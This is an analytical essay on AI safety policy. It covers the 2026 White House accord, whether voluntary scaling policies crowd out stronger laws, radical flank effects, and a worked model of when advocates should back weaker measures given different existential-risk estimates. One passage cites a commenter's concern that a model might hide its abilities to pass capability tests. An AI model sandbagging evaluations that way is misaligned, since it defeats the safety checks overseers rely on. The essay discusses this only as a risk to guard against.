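On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (September 2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. NDTV Profit (September 2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, reported that the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding".

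The accord's provision for an auditor goes beyond SB 53, whose supporters gave up independent audits to get the bill passed, but a company can choose a lenient auditor or withdraw. The companies kept their earlier White House commitments unevenly, which is not encouraging. Trump promised to name someone to oversee the accord. Five days later he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (Gizmodo, October 2026).

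The accord nearly meets the conditions under which Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest crowding out. Its promises are modest, and its signatories include most of the leading American developers. A legislator who wants a reason to vote against a stricter bill can now say that the industry has already agreed to outside audits.

Trump came close to making that argument. On the day of the signing, he presented the accord as a way for companies to police themselves and vowed never to "stifle" AI. But he had opposed binding rules before the accord existed. By 14 September, he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, September 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*). The accord can't have caused his opposition, but it could make that opposition easier to defend in Congress.

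Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, used a voluntary measure more directly in mid-September, when he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). He was arguing against a collective slowdown, not a law, but the argument that companies don't need to be forced to stop if each can be trusted to stop when it should would work equally well against a law.

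Voluntary safety work can also make a law harder to pass by making its supporters look self-interested. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda" meant to slow its rivals, as Nolan (2026) recalls in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. Anthropic rejects the charge. Sacks was arguing against regulation, whereas the critics of 2023 feared that companies would capture the rules to keep them weak. Both criticisms are easier to make when a company is a law's most prominent supporter.

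### Stronger demands in 2026

In 2026, AI companies themselves were calling for slower AI development, which suggests that voluntary policies had not eliminated demand for stronger measures. In June, Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors. It supported a pause if several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop under the same conditions. Nolan pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its own pause pledge four months earlier and had just confidentially filed to go public. She thought its competitors were unlikely to agree to a pause.

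Anthropic's support for a joint pause is consistent with its opposition to stopping alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in February that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", and a joint pause would avoid that problem. But a promise to stop if all the others do requires nothing of Anthropic until they agree, so the company can sincerely support a pause and never have to carry one out.

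In July, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

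Anthropic committed to only one of Amodei's proposals, outside evaluators, and Altman promised to match it. Neither company slowed down because of the essay, although OpenAI paused some work later that month after an incident. Seventeen days after the essay appeared, the two companies signed the White House Accord, whose main terms covered audits and internal controls. The stronger demand, to slow down, had not been dropped, but the companies had so far acted only on the proposals that didn't require it.

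In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. The survey predates the accord, so it can't show whether the accord reassured anyone. General questions like this one also tend to get more agreement than questions about a specific bill with named costs. In the carbon tax experiments, support fell by about 26 points when the researchers described the tax as painful.

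### Why the order of events can't settle the question

In 2026, Trump and Zuckerberg pointed to voluntary measures while resisting anything stronger, which seems to support the view that weak measures displace stronger ones. But executives who had spent three years writing voluntary policies also began asking for mandatory rules or a joint slowdown, so the policies may have helped lead to stronger proposals. Neither development is enough to establish what the policies caused.

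The break-ins of July 2026 could explain both. After AI agents attacked real organisations, politicians wanted to be seen to act, companies wanted to show they were responsible, and people who already favoured strict rules had a better argument. All of that might have happened even if nobody had written an RSP.

Comparing industries with and without voluntary codes can also be misleading. If firms regulate themselves because they expect a law, as Maxwell and colleagues argue, codes will appear mostly where a law was already likely. Suppose 100 industries each have a 70% chance of getting a law, and another 100 each have a 10% chance. Every industry in the first group adopts a code, which lowers its chance of a law to 50%, and none in the second group does. About 50 of the industries with codes would then get laws, compared with about 10 of those without. Codes would seem to make laws much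 more likely, even though they had prevented about 20.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that a weak measure displaced a law that was never going to pass. A government that has already decided not to legislate may ask companies for promises instead, as Trump's remarks before the accord suggest he did. If Congress then passes nothing, the accord will seem to be the reason.

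The survey experiments avoid both mistakes because the researchers chose at random who would consider the weaker measure. They are the best reason to take crowding out seriously, and they also show that being candid about a measure's limits can reduce it. But they measure opinion, and in California the governor alone made the decision that mattered most in 2024.

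## Listing what advocates concede and what they can ask in return

The carbon tax experiments suggest that advocates can call a measure weak without losing support for it. This helps because several drawbacks of backing a weaker proposal come from how its supporters describe it. Other drawbacks come from the compromise itself and remain even when everyone speaks plainly. The debate over responsible scaling policies (RSPs) has produced six concessions, each with a defence.

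### Letting scaling continue until someone shows danger

Akash objected in 2023 that RSPs let companies keep scaling until tests showed danger, instead of making them prove safety first. Campos explained that this default matters because, in risk management, "we don't know" counts as a failure. Engineers can show that a nuclear plant is very unlikely to cause a large catastrophe because they know how plants work and fail. Nobody understands large language models that well, so a rule that lets companies proceed when evidence is missing is most lenient where people understand least. Campos quoted the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. NASA had seen hot gas damage the seals on earlier flights, and Feynman wrote that surviving this damage before did not guarantee surviving it again.

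A good RSP would require a safety argument before each risky step, and the commenter who answered Akash counted passing capability tests as one. He listed ways this argument could fail. A model might learn to hide its abilities before it could do the tested tasks, or a route to disaster might be easier than those tasks. Abilities might also jump between rounds of tests, and he thought most of the remaining danger came from such jumps.

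Anthropic's later behaviour partly supports the defence. When it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it treated doubt about the risk as a reason to add safeguards, but it continued scaling. Karnofsky said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), his account of the latest rewrite, that METR's original text had probably overestimated how willing policymakers were to assume that AI is dangerous until proven safe. If they became more willing, he would recommend rules inspired by the US Food and Drug Administration, under which developers would have to make the case that their risks are low.

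An advocate can therefore accept the weaker rule in a company's policy but reject it in a law. The European Code is already stricter, because it includes a rule on holding back.

### Calling the result responsible

Campos complained that calling the policies "responsible scaling" presumes that scaling is responsible before anyone has run the safety test. Given the 1% yearly risk that several experts had suggested to him for an ASL-3 system, he thought the accurate name was "catastrophic scaling". Another critic allowed that a company with an RSP might be more responsible than one without, but the name makes no such comparison.

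Even Christiano found this kind of complaint reasonable, and the name has since become less common. In 2023 OpenAI said it preferred "Risk-Informed Development Policy" because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without much more scale. It later settled on "Preparedness Framework". Google DeepMind chose "Frontier Safety Framework", while Anthropic kept the original name. California's SB 53 refers to a "frontier AI framework".

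This is the easiest of the six concessions to avoid. An advocate writing to a legislator can call the document a voluntary safety policy, which makes the legislator less likely to mistake the company's title for a finding that it is scaling responsibly.

### Saying less than one believes

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, made the most personal charge in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They wanted a stop to all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work).

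Leahy and Gabe said they kept meeting people who believed that AI progress should stop but thought a halt was infeasible. These people campaigned for something feasible instead, and kept quiet about the halt so that officials would listen. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, because it predictably leaves others with false beliefs. They said it also did practical damage. People told them many times that they were a minority voice, and that most of the AI safety community saw an acceptable way to continue scaling. Companies used this apparent consensus against them. They wanted leading organisations to announce that progress would stop in a sane world, and that if it continued, there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die.

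Several readers rejected the word "lying". One compared supporting RSPs to campaigning for a $15 minimum wage because it is more likely to pass than the $20 you want, which is honest provided you don't misrepresent your preference. Another asked whether most people at these organisations believed the proposed statement. If they didn't, the demand to announce it treated sincere disagreement as deceit. Leahy and Gabe had accused Christiano of the "loudest silence", but he published his view of a pause at almost the same time, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*.

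The minimum-wage comparison rebuts the accusation of lying, but it doesn't resolve the practical complaint. A legislator who hears twenty experts ask for $15 and none mention $20 will reasonably conclude that experts want $15.

Something similar happened at a US Senate hearing in May 2023. A senator quoted Sam Altman's earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then asked about jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. When asked again, Altman described something much milder than extinction, saying he feared causing "significant harm to the world".

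Karnofsky did roughly what the critics wanted: in the same post that backed RSPs, he said he would prefer a pause and stricter regulation. He worried that people might think he opposed a pause because he wasn't actively campaigning for one, and said he didn't want to be even a small obstacle to it. Akash praised the post and wrote that he would have been less critical of METR and Anthropic if they had been as clear.

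That is a large gain from a few sentences. But Karnofsky was writing for a forum whose readers already worried about AI. Candour can change policy only if it reaches the official who receives the endorsement, so both views belong in the same letter or testimony.

### Bargaining over a lethal risk

METR presented RSPs as a "pragmatic middle ground", and Karnofsky called them a "robustly good compromise". One commenter objected to the assumption that compromise was the right response, arguing that if someone wanted to kill you, you wouldn't negotiate over how many limbs to lose. The commenter thought this was fairly close to the real situation, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 25%.

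The commenter also denied opposing an improvement. They argued that an RSP improves on the status quo only if people don't mistake it for sufficient progress, and that a company has more reason to pass its tests than to make sure its systems are safe.

Karnofsky replied that he had not taken compromise for granted. A proposal's ability to unite people counts in its favour, other things being equal, but doesn't settle whether to support it.

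His reply is fair, and the comparison with a killer is misleading in one way. Refusing to bargain makes sense for a victim who can fight or escape, but safety advocates in 2023 had no power to stop the companies from scaling, whether or not they supported RSPs. The comparison still holds in that agreement has value to the other side, since a company looks more respectable when people who fear its product endorse its safety policy. Advocates can welcome the safeguards without giving the company that respectability by saying that the policy is better than nothing but the remaining risk is unacceptable.

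People also disagree about whether partial progress helps. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that he looks for the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". He doesn't think the world must either adopt dramatically better safety measures or face near-certain disaster. Someone who thinks those are the only two options has much less to gain from a compromise.

### Spending staff, money and attention

Work on a weak policy takes time from other work. In 2023, Akash worried mainly that it would take up politicians' attention. Karnofsky later described problems inside companies, which he was well placed to see. The people who carry out an RSP are often those who care most about safety, and compliance can pull them away from what should be their top priorities. When staff think a required measure is unreasonable, they may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. Expensive measures with small benefits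 can also turn colleagues against safety work in general.

Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on the alternative. A commenter on Karnofsky's 2023 post proposed one that needed no legislation. If the public saw AI work as reckless, people could make it shameful to join, fund or supply an AI company, and the commenter thought this could stop the industry for decades. The leading companies employed only a few thousand people. Another commenter agreed that a vocal minority might be enough, as it had been for opponents of genetically modified crops. A third thought the public might accept a limit on training but would object to a pause that also covered chips, because that would effectively dismantle companies such as Nvidia and eliminate many jobs.

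None of them had evidence from AI, so nobody could say how much a campaign of that kind would achieve with the money and people that went into RSPs. Some organisations also give up more than others by working on a modest bill. A group of lawyers who draft good amendments gives up little, because they may be poor at organising a march. A funder gives up more, because the same grant could pay for either kind of work.

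### Vouching for a promise that the company withdraws

An advocate who praises a commitment shares the embarrassment if the company drops it, as Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0. The damage can also affect decisions that seem unrelated. Habryka described talking to people who thought it vital for the United States to develop powerful AI before China. When he said that China would simply steal the models, they answered that Anthropic had committed to withstanding that kind of theft, so that level of security had to be possible. He thought some of them would have changed their strategy considerably if they had known how far out of reach it was. Karnofsky himself cites a report by RAND, a research institute, that described the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

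Karnofsky argues that RSPs never depended on ironclad promises, because public goals put pressure on a company anyway and legislators can adopt a safeguard whether or not any company has promised to keep it. On this view, advocates lose little credibility when a company changes its goals if they presented its policy as a set of goals, but they lose more if they told legislators that the company had bound itself to stop. Karnofsky also expects companies with little interest in safety to abandon their commitments as soon as they become burdensome, and he thinks this will hurt the credibility of safety advocates generally.

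Demanding more carries a similar danger. Karnofsky warned in 2023 that a badly designed pause might end with people deciding its supporters had "cried wolf". Development could then move faster than it would have without the pause.

Before praising a commitment, an advocate can ask whether anyone knows how to keep it and what keeping it would cost. Either question would have raised doubts about Anthropic's promise to withstand state hackers, years before the company gave it up.

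### Conditions to attach

Many of these drawbacks are smaller if advocates attach conditions to their support. Campos wanted the policies renamed, and wanted each one to open with a disclaimer and point to a second document listing the measures that would be sufficient. Companies could promise to follow those measures if every other large developer did the same, enforcement was reliable, and the government let them coordinate despite antitrust law.

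The table adds some conditions that apply mainly to laws, and gives the closest that anyone has come to obtaining each one.

| Condition | What it guards against | How far anyone has obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| A modest name | Officials mistaking a title for a finding | Partly: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and California use "framework", but Anthropic kept "responsible" |
| A disclaimer | False reassurance | Partly: METR wrote that RSPs were no substitute for regulation, and Anthropic admits that it cannot solve the problem alone |
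| A pointer to sufficient policies | Legislators copying the weaker text | Mostly, at Anthropic, which publishes recommendations for the whole industry |
| No preemption | Losing stronger state laws | Not secured: the Senate rejected a ban on enforcing state AI laws in 2025, but could vote differently next time |
| Review dates | A first draft becoming permanent | Partly: under the European Code, companies review their frameworks at least once a year |
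| Outside audit | Companies marking their own work | Illinois from 2028; the European Code requires outside evaluation, with exemptions |
| Automatic tightening | A new political fight over every improvement | Barely: the Illinois audits start on a fixed date, but SB 53 sets no safeguards that rise with a model's abilities |
| A duty to advocate regulation | Companies using competition as an excuse | Weakly: Anthropic must report what it has done to encourage regulation if it proceeds with high-risk models |

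The clearest success is in pointing to policies that would be sufficient. Anthropic's current policy presents recommendations for industry-wide safety before the company's own plans. Karnofsky wanted recommendations the company could stand behind if governments asked what would make the risks low. They are fairly general because he thinks nobody can yet list the right safeguards for the most capable models. They give legislators a principle to work from but leave most of the bill to be written.

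Outside review has met more resistance, and Karnofsky was unusually open about why. A reviewer gets access to highly sensitive information and the standing to criticise the company in public, and the company can't easily answer unreasonable criticism without revealing private details. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits most likely to do the reviewing. Karnofsky thought Anthropic should ideally require reviews at a somewhat lower level of capability than it had chosen, and said that lack of time partly explained the choice.

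A law could remove some of these difficulties. A regulator could choose the auditor and pay for the work with a fee on all developers, so that neither the company nor its staff would control the auditor's income. Advocates who ask for audits should also ask who selects the auditor.

Laws that tighten automatically deserve more attention than they have had. Such a law could require audits from a set date, protection against theft by criminal groups once a model passes one threshold, and government approval before training beyond a higher one. The stricter terms would take effect later without another vote. Hubinger observes that companies give up future profits more readily than present ones, so they might fight such terms less hard. Anthropic's first policy worked in much the same way, but the company removed the strictest terms as they came closer to taking effect. A statute would be harder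 to change, though companies would still have years to lobby for its repeal. Dates are also more reliable triggers than a company's own test results, which the company can delay.

A condition works only if the other side believes the advocate might withhold support. In 2024, Anthropic withheld its support from SB 1047 and won some of the changes it wanted. Safety groups can do the same with a sponsor who needs their support, as long as they state their terms early and have decided which ones matter most. They don't need anyone's agreement to use a plainer name for a policy, call it insufficient or publish the stronger law they would prefer.

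### Dividing the work between groups

Some groups can bargain over bills while others demand a halt. Campaigners often call these the inside game and the outside game. A reader of *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* who worked in animal advocacy doubted that other social movements would have achieved anything by refusing to compromise. Another reader thought that people like Leahy helped the bargainers by acting as a radical flank, a more extreme part of a movement that affects how the public sees the moderates.

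*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the idea in two experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals. The group either held peaceful demonstrations or used radical tactics such as blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks in blood. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. People supported the moderates slightly more when the first group had used radical tactics. In the second experiment, on climate activism, average support for the moderates rose from 69 to 73.

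Radical aims had no clear effect on support for the moderates in the first experiment, although they sharply reduced support for the group that held them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, while PauseAI campaigns for a global pause and ControlAI for a ban on superintelligence. These demands go much further than a transparency law, but the groups mostly rely on writing, lobbying and lawful protest. If Simpson and colleagues are right, such groups won't do much to make the supporters of a modest bill look reasonable. The radical tactics in the experiment included advocating violence, which would be wrong as well as unpopular.

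The design may also have exaggerated the benefit. Simpson and colleagues note that participants read about both groups in quick succession, which encourages people to contrast them. Outside a laboratory, opponents can try to link the moderates with the radicals.

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found a less consistent pattern in *The Radical Flank*. They showed fake newspaper articles to 485 people in a study of protests over a British university's catering, and to 455 people in a study of an American movement against fracking. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the first study, but in the second it reduced support for the radicals instead. They also found that people who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

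Evidence from real protests suggests a small effect. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports a survey of 1,415 people about Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads and disrupted sporting events. People who became more aware of it also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) describe the support for flank effects in surveys around real events as very small.

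Berglund and colleagues also asked whether Just Stop Oil had damaged its own cause. They separated the effect on a demand from the effect on the movement making it, looking at both public opinion and government policy. The group had not turned the public or policymakers against Britain's climate targets, and it had pushed politicians to address its demand for an end to new oil and gas licences. Its effect on support for climate activism was less clear. Newspapers filed stories about it under civil unrest and crime far more often than under climate change, and judges sentenced five of its activists to four or five years in prison. The case suggests that a loud demand can draw attention to an issue without discrediting it, but that the people making it may suffer for it.

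For AI, the better argument for dividing the work among advocates is that somebody needs to keep asking for the stronger proposal. If every group asks only for transparency, officials have no reason to think anyone wants more. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that at least someone should be trying to win a pause, though he was unsure whether to campaign for one himself. Even a failed attempt would show how far the public could be mobilised and what partial victories were likely.

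An organization can also play more than one role. The Future of Life Institute backed SB 53, a modest bill, without having to withdraw its earlier call for a pause.

The arrangement fails if the bargainers disown those who ask for more. Simpson and colleagues point out that moderates may try to win public support by separating themselves from radicals. Leahy and Gabe complained of something similar, that Amodei had used RSPs to frame a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. A bargainer who sincerely thinks a halt would be a mistake can say so. But one who privately favours a halt and says the same would be gaining influence by making a halt less likely, which is what Leahy and Gabe condemned. Such a bargainer can instead tell officials that the bill is what can pass this year, that it leaves most of the danger in place, and that the people asking for a halt have good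 reasons.

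## Calculating when to accept the weaker proposal, for different beliefs about existential risk

An advocate who has settled on honest wording still has to decide whether to back the bill. A small calculation shows why it is usually a mistake to base this decision on how dangerous AI is, with people who expect disaster holding out for something strong and everyone else taking what they can get. The numbers are illustrative, except where they come from a named person or survey.

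### The model

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | The existential risk if neither measure passes |
| w | The fraction of that risk that the weak measure removes |
| S | The fraction that the strong measure removes |
| s1, s0 | The chance that the strong measure passes if advocates back the weak one (s1) or oppose it (s0) |
| p, q | The chance that the weak measure passes when the strong one fails, if advocates back it (p) or oppose it (q) |

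If advocates back the weak measure, the strong one passes with probability s1 and removes r·S of the risk. If it fails, the weak one passes with probability p and removes r·w. On average, backing therefore removes r × [s1·S + (1 − s1)·p·w]. Opposing removes r × [s0·S + (1 − s0)·q·w]. Backing is better when:

s1·S + (1 − s1)·p·w > s0·S + (1 − s0)·q·w

The risk r multiplies both sides, so it cancels, and a high estimate of the risk does not by itself favour holding out. Suppose backing the weaker proposal would remove 8% of the risk and opposing it would remove 10%. Those are reductions of 0.8 and 1 percentage points for someone who puts the risk at 10%, and 4 and 5 points for someone who puts it at 50%. The second person has more to lose from a wrong decision, but opposing is better for both.

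The model assumes that the strong measure replaces the weak one if it passes, and that advocates care only about the average amount of risk removed. It also ignores what the measures cost.

### Three worked cases

Suppose advocates' support raises the weak measure's chance of passing from 50% to 80% (q = 0.5, p = 0.8), and the strong measure has a 10% chance if they oppose the weak one (s0 = 0.10).

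| Weak measure removes (w) | Strong measure removes (S) | Average removed by opposing | Average removed by backing if s1 is zero | Back the weak measure unless s1 falls below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 50% | 72% | No limit: back it even at zero |
| 20% | 80% | 17% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 80% | 10.25% | 4% | 8.2% |

If the weak measure removes 90% of the risk, it is nearly as good as the strong one and much easier to get, so advocates should take it even if that leaves the strong one no chance of being adopted. If it removes 20%, they can still be right to back it when doing so cuts the strong measure's chance by more than four-fifths. If it removes 5%, they should back it only if that chance falls by less than a fifth.

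Rearranging the inequality gives the largest fall in the strong measure's chance that advocates should accept:

(1 − s0)·(p − q)·w / (S − p·w)

The term p − q is how much advocates' support changes the weak measure's chance of passing. It's easy to overlook because people argue about whether a bill is good, not whether it needs their support. If the bill in the bottom row had a 75% chance of passing even if advocates opposed it, the largest acceptable fall would shrink from 1.8 percentage points to 0.3. SB 53 won its final Senate vote easily, so a late endorsement from one more safety group probably made little difference.

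A single group can use the same formula with smaller numbers. If its support raises the weak bill's chance of passing from 50% to 51%, the group should accept a drop in the strong measure's chance of up to about 0.25 percentage points when w is 20%, but only about 0.06 points when w is 5%.

Two results hold whatever the exact numbers are. The first is that if the stepping-stone claim is right, s1 is higher than s0, and backing the weak measure is always better than holding out, as long as support does not make it less likely to pass. The second is that holding out makes little sense if the strong measure would not work well either. Christiano's sceptic once forecast that a strong treaty would cut the risk from about 60% to 50%, though he later disowned the figure. That forecast would make S about 17%, and an advocate who believed it should back even a measure that removes 5%, whatever the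 value of s1.

The model gives a rough test for when to demand conditions. A weak measure contributes p·w when the strong one fails, so a condition that doubles w is worth demanding unless it more than halves the chance of passage, provided it doesn't change s1. If independent audits would raise w from 5% to 10%, advocates should insist on them even if that cuts the bill's chance from 80% to 50%.

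### When the strong measure has a cost

A halt could delay new medicines, give governments dangerous powers of surveillance, or let a country that ignores it take the lead. Let c be the extra harm of this kind from the strong measure compared with the weak one, in the same units as r. For example, c = 0.02 means that this extra harm is as bad as a 2% chance of an existential catastrophe. The strong measure is worth it when r(S − w) exceeds c.

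With S = 0.8 and w = 0.05, that happens when r is above about 2.7%. If the weak measure removes 90% of the risk and the strong one 95%, the threshold rises to 40%, because the strong measure removes only 5 percentage points more.

Once the model includes cost, the decision therefore depends on r again. Someone who puts r at 1% would think the strong measure in this example did more harm than good. They should back the weak measure only if s1 is below about 11%, so a convincing argument that the weak measure leads to stronger law would be a reason to oppose it. Trade groups that dislike strict regulation may reason this way when they oppose modest bills.

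When r is well above the line, cost matters much less. At r = 10%, an advocate should back the weak measure unless s1 falls below 7.6%. At r = 50%, the threshold is 8.1%, compared with 8.2% when there was no cost. On this model, two people who put the risk at 10% and 50% have almost no reason to vote differently.

### How high people put the risk

The largest recent survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has run such surveys since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers gave a median chance of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

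The median had doubled since the 2023 round. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for that round, from 1,321 answers to the same question. Both medians are above the 2.7% line in the example.

These figures have serious weaknesses. AI Impacts invited researchers at nearly 20,000 email addresses, and about a tenth replied. It thinks the survey probably under-represents people at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey because he thought many of the questions assumed the viewpoint of people who expect catastrophe. He argued that such framing itself promotes the idea of an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

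Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers about their concerns. Karanam concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most were not worried about existential risk from AI. Only 3% named it as their main concern in an open question. Portfolio points out that this doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, since a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else from day to day.

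In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, asked a narrower question about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. This probability differs from r because most disasters on that scale would leave survivors who could rebuild, while a permanent loss of human control might kill few people. But the answers suggest that someone's r should depend heavily on how fast they expect AI to improve.

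Groups that already care about the subject give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer before the event, held at Harvard, was in the 40–60% range. Fifty-nine attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who lead work on such risks, gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One critic objected that the organisers had chosen people with similar views.

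In an earlier forecasting tournament, estimates of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, even after excluding seven people who answered zero. Averaging answers that far apart doesn't show which forecasters understand the problem. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", while calling a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade not unreasonable.

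### Setting a limit on what remains

Campos wanted companies to state how much risk they would accept. An advocate who adopts such a limit no longer cares only about the average reduction in risk. Suppose the limit is a 1% residual risk, the weak measure removes 5% of the risk, and the strong one removes 80%. Starting from r = 4%, the weak measure leaves 3.8% and the strong one leaves 0.8%, so only the strong one meets the limit. If meeting the limit is all that counts, the weak measure is worth nothing, and advocates should back it only if s1 is at least as high as s0.

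Starting from r = 10%, the strong measure leaves 2%, so it also fails to meet the limit. Under a rigid limit, a fall from 10% to 2% would count as worthless, although with eight billion people alive it would prevent 640 million expected deaths if the danger is extinction. This is a good reason to use a limit to decide whether a company may proceed, rather than which help to accept. An advocate can back a bill that removes a twentieth of the risk and still say that no company should be building a system that carries the remaining risk.

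### How much time is left

Short timelines favour measures that can pass now. Suppose the danger is spread evenly over the next five years and the strong measure would take three years to pass. It would then cover only two years of the danger, so S would fall from 80% to 32%. Advocates should then back a weak measure that takes effect at once and removes 5% of the danger unless s1 falls below about 5%, instead of 8.2%. If the strong measure can't pass in time, s1 and s0 are both zero and any useful weak measure is worth backing.

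But short timelines also leave little time to strengthen a weak law. If legislators have a 5% chance each year of turning it into a strong one, they have a 14% chance of doing so within three years and 56% within sixteen. An advocate who expects dangerous AI by 2029 should therefore judge a bill mainly by what it does on the day it takes effect. One who expects it in the 2040s has more reason to care about review dates and who will defend the law.

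Researchers' forecasts don't settle which of these advocates is right. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation only by 2098. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Among the summit attendees, 22% thought there was at least a 50% chance of AI able to automate most jobs by 2030. Attendees with shorter timelines tended to give higher estimates of r, though the link was weak.

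### Small gains or all-or-nothing

People with a high r often think w is small. If the risk is high because alignment is extremely hard, modest safeguards probably won't be enough. So although the inequality doesn't contain r, a person's reasons for a high r can change the answer by lowering their estimate of w.

Safety researchers often use a logistic success curve, an S-shaped line that shows how the chance of survival rises with the quality of humanity's efforts. The curve is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. It assumes that success requires passing some threshold of quality, and that uncertainty about whether humanity will pass it follows a particular bell-shaped distribution. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky placed the Earth in the "basement" of this curve, where "doubling our chances of survival will only take them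 from 0% to 0%".

On such a curve, the same improvement multiplies the odds of survival (the chance of survival divided by the chance of disaster) by the same amount, whatever the starting risk. Christiano gave an example in reply to Yudkowsky. Suppose Christiano thought the risk was 20% and Yudkowsky thought it was 99%, and researchers then had a major success on an important problem. Christiano might lower his estimate to 10% and Yudkowsky might lower his to 98%. The odds of survival would roughly double by both estimates, even though Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk barely changed. Christiano liked this measure because people who disagree about the total risk can still agree on how much an advance helps.

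The next table applies this idea to the choice between measures, assuming that the weak measure doubles the odds of survival and the strong one multiplies them by 50. p, q and s0 are as before.

| Risk with no measure | Weak measure removes | Strong measure removes | Back the weak measure unless s1 falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 98% | No limit: back it even at zero |
| 50% | 33% | 96% | No limit: back it even at zero |
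| 90% | 9% | 83% | 6.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 33% | 9.2% |

This is the strongest support for the intuition that pessimists should hold out for the strong measure. For advocates who put existential risk at 99%, the weak measure is worth so little that they should accept almost no reduction in the strong measure's chance of passing to get it. But the intuition is wrong for anyone who puts the risk at 20% or even 50%, including the median summit attendee.

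Karnofsky rejects the assumption behind the table and looks for incremental gains. The people who disagree with him see a single hard problem that humanity will either solve or fail to solve. Someone who sees many separate dangers, such as a stolen model this year and a badly monitored one the next, will expect each safeguard to remove some of the risk. Nobody has observed enough AI catastrophes to measure how risk changes as safeguards are added, so the dispute depends on how each side thinks AI systems would fail.

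Being unsure about the curve favours the marginal view. An advocate might put 90% probability on the risk being 99% and 10% on it being 50%. A measure that doubles the odds of survival would remove about 1 percentage point of risk in the first case and 17 in the second. The average is about 2.5 points, and roughly two-thirds of that comes from the case the advocate thinks unlikely. A pessimist who has some doubt should therefore value weak measures much more than the bottom row suggests.

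Yudkowsky's advice can also favor accepting the weaker proposal. He suggested measuring progress by the logarithm of the odds of survival, partly to discourage people from betting everything on one miracle because they think nothing else could save them. An advocate who used this measure would back the weak measure in the table unless s1 fell below about 4.4%, whatever the starting risk, because r cancels again. One commenter argued that using logarithms ignores the extra value of effort in worlds where it does the most good.

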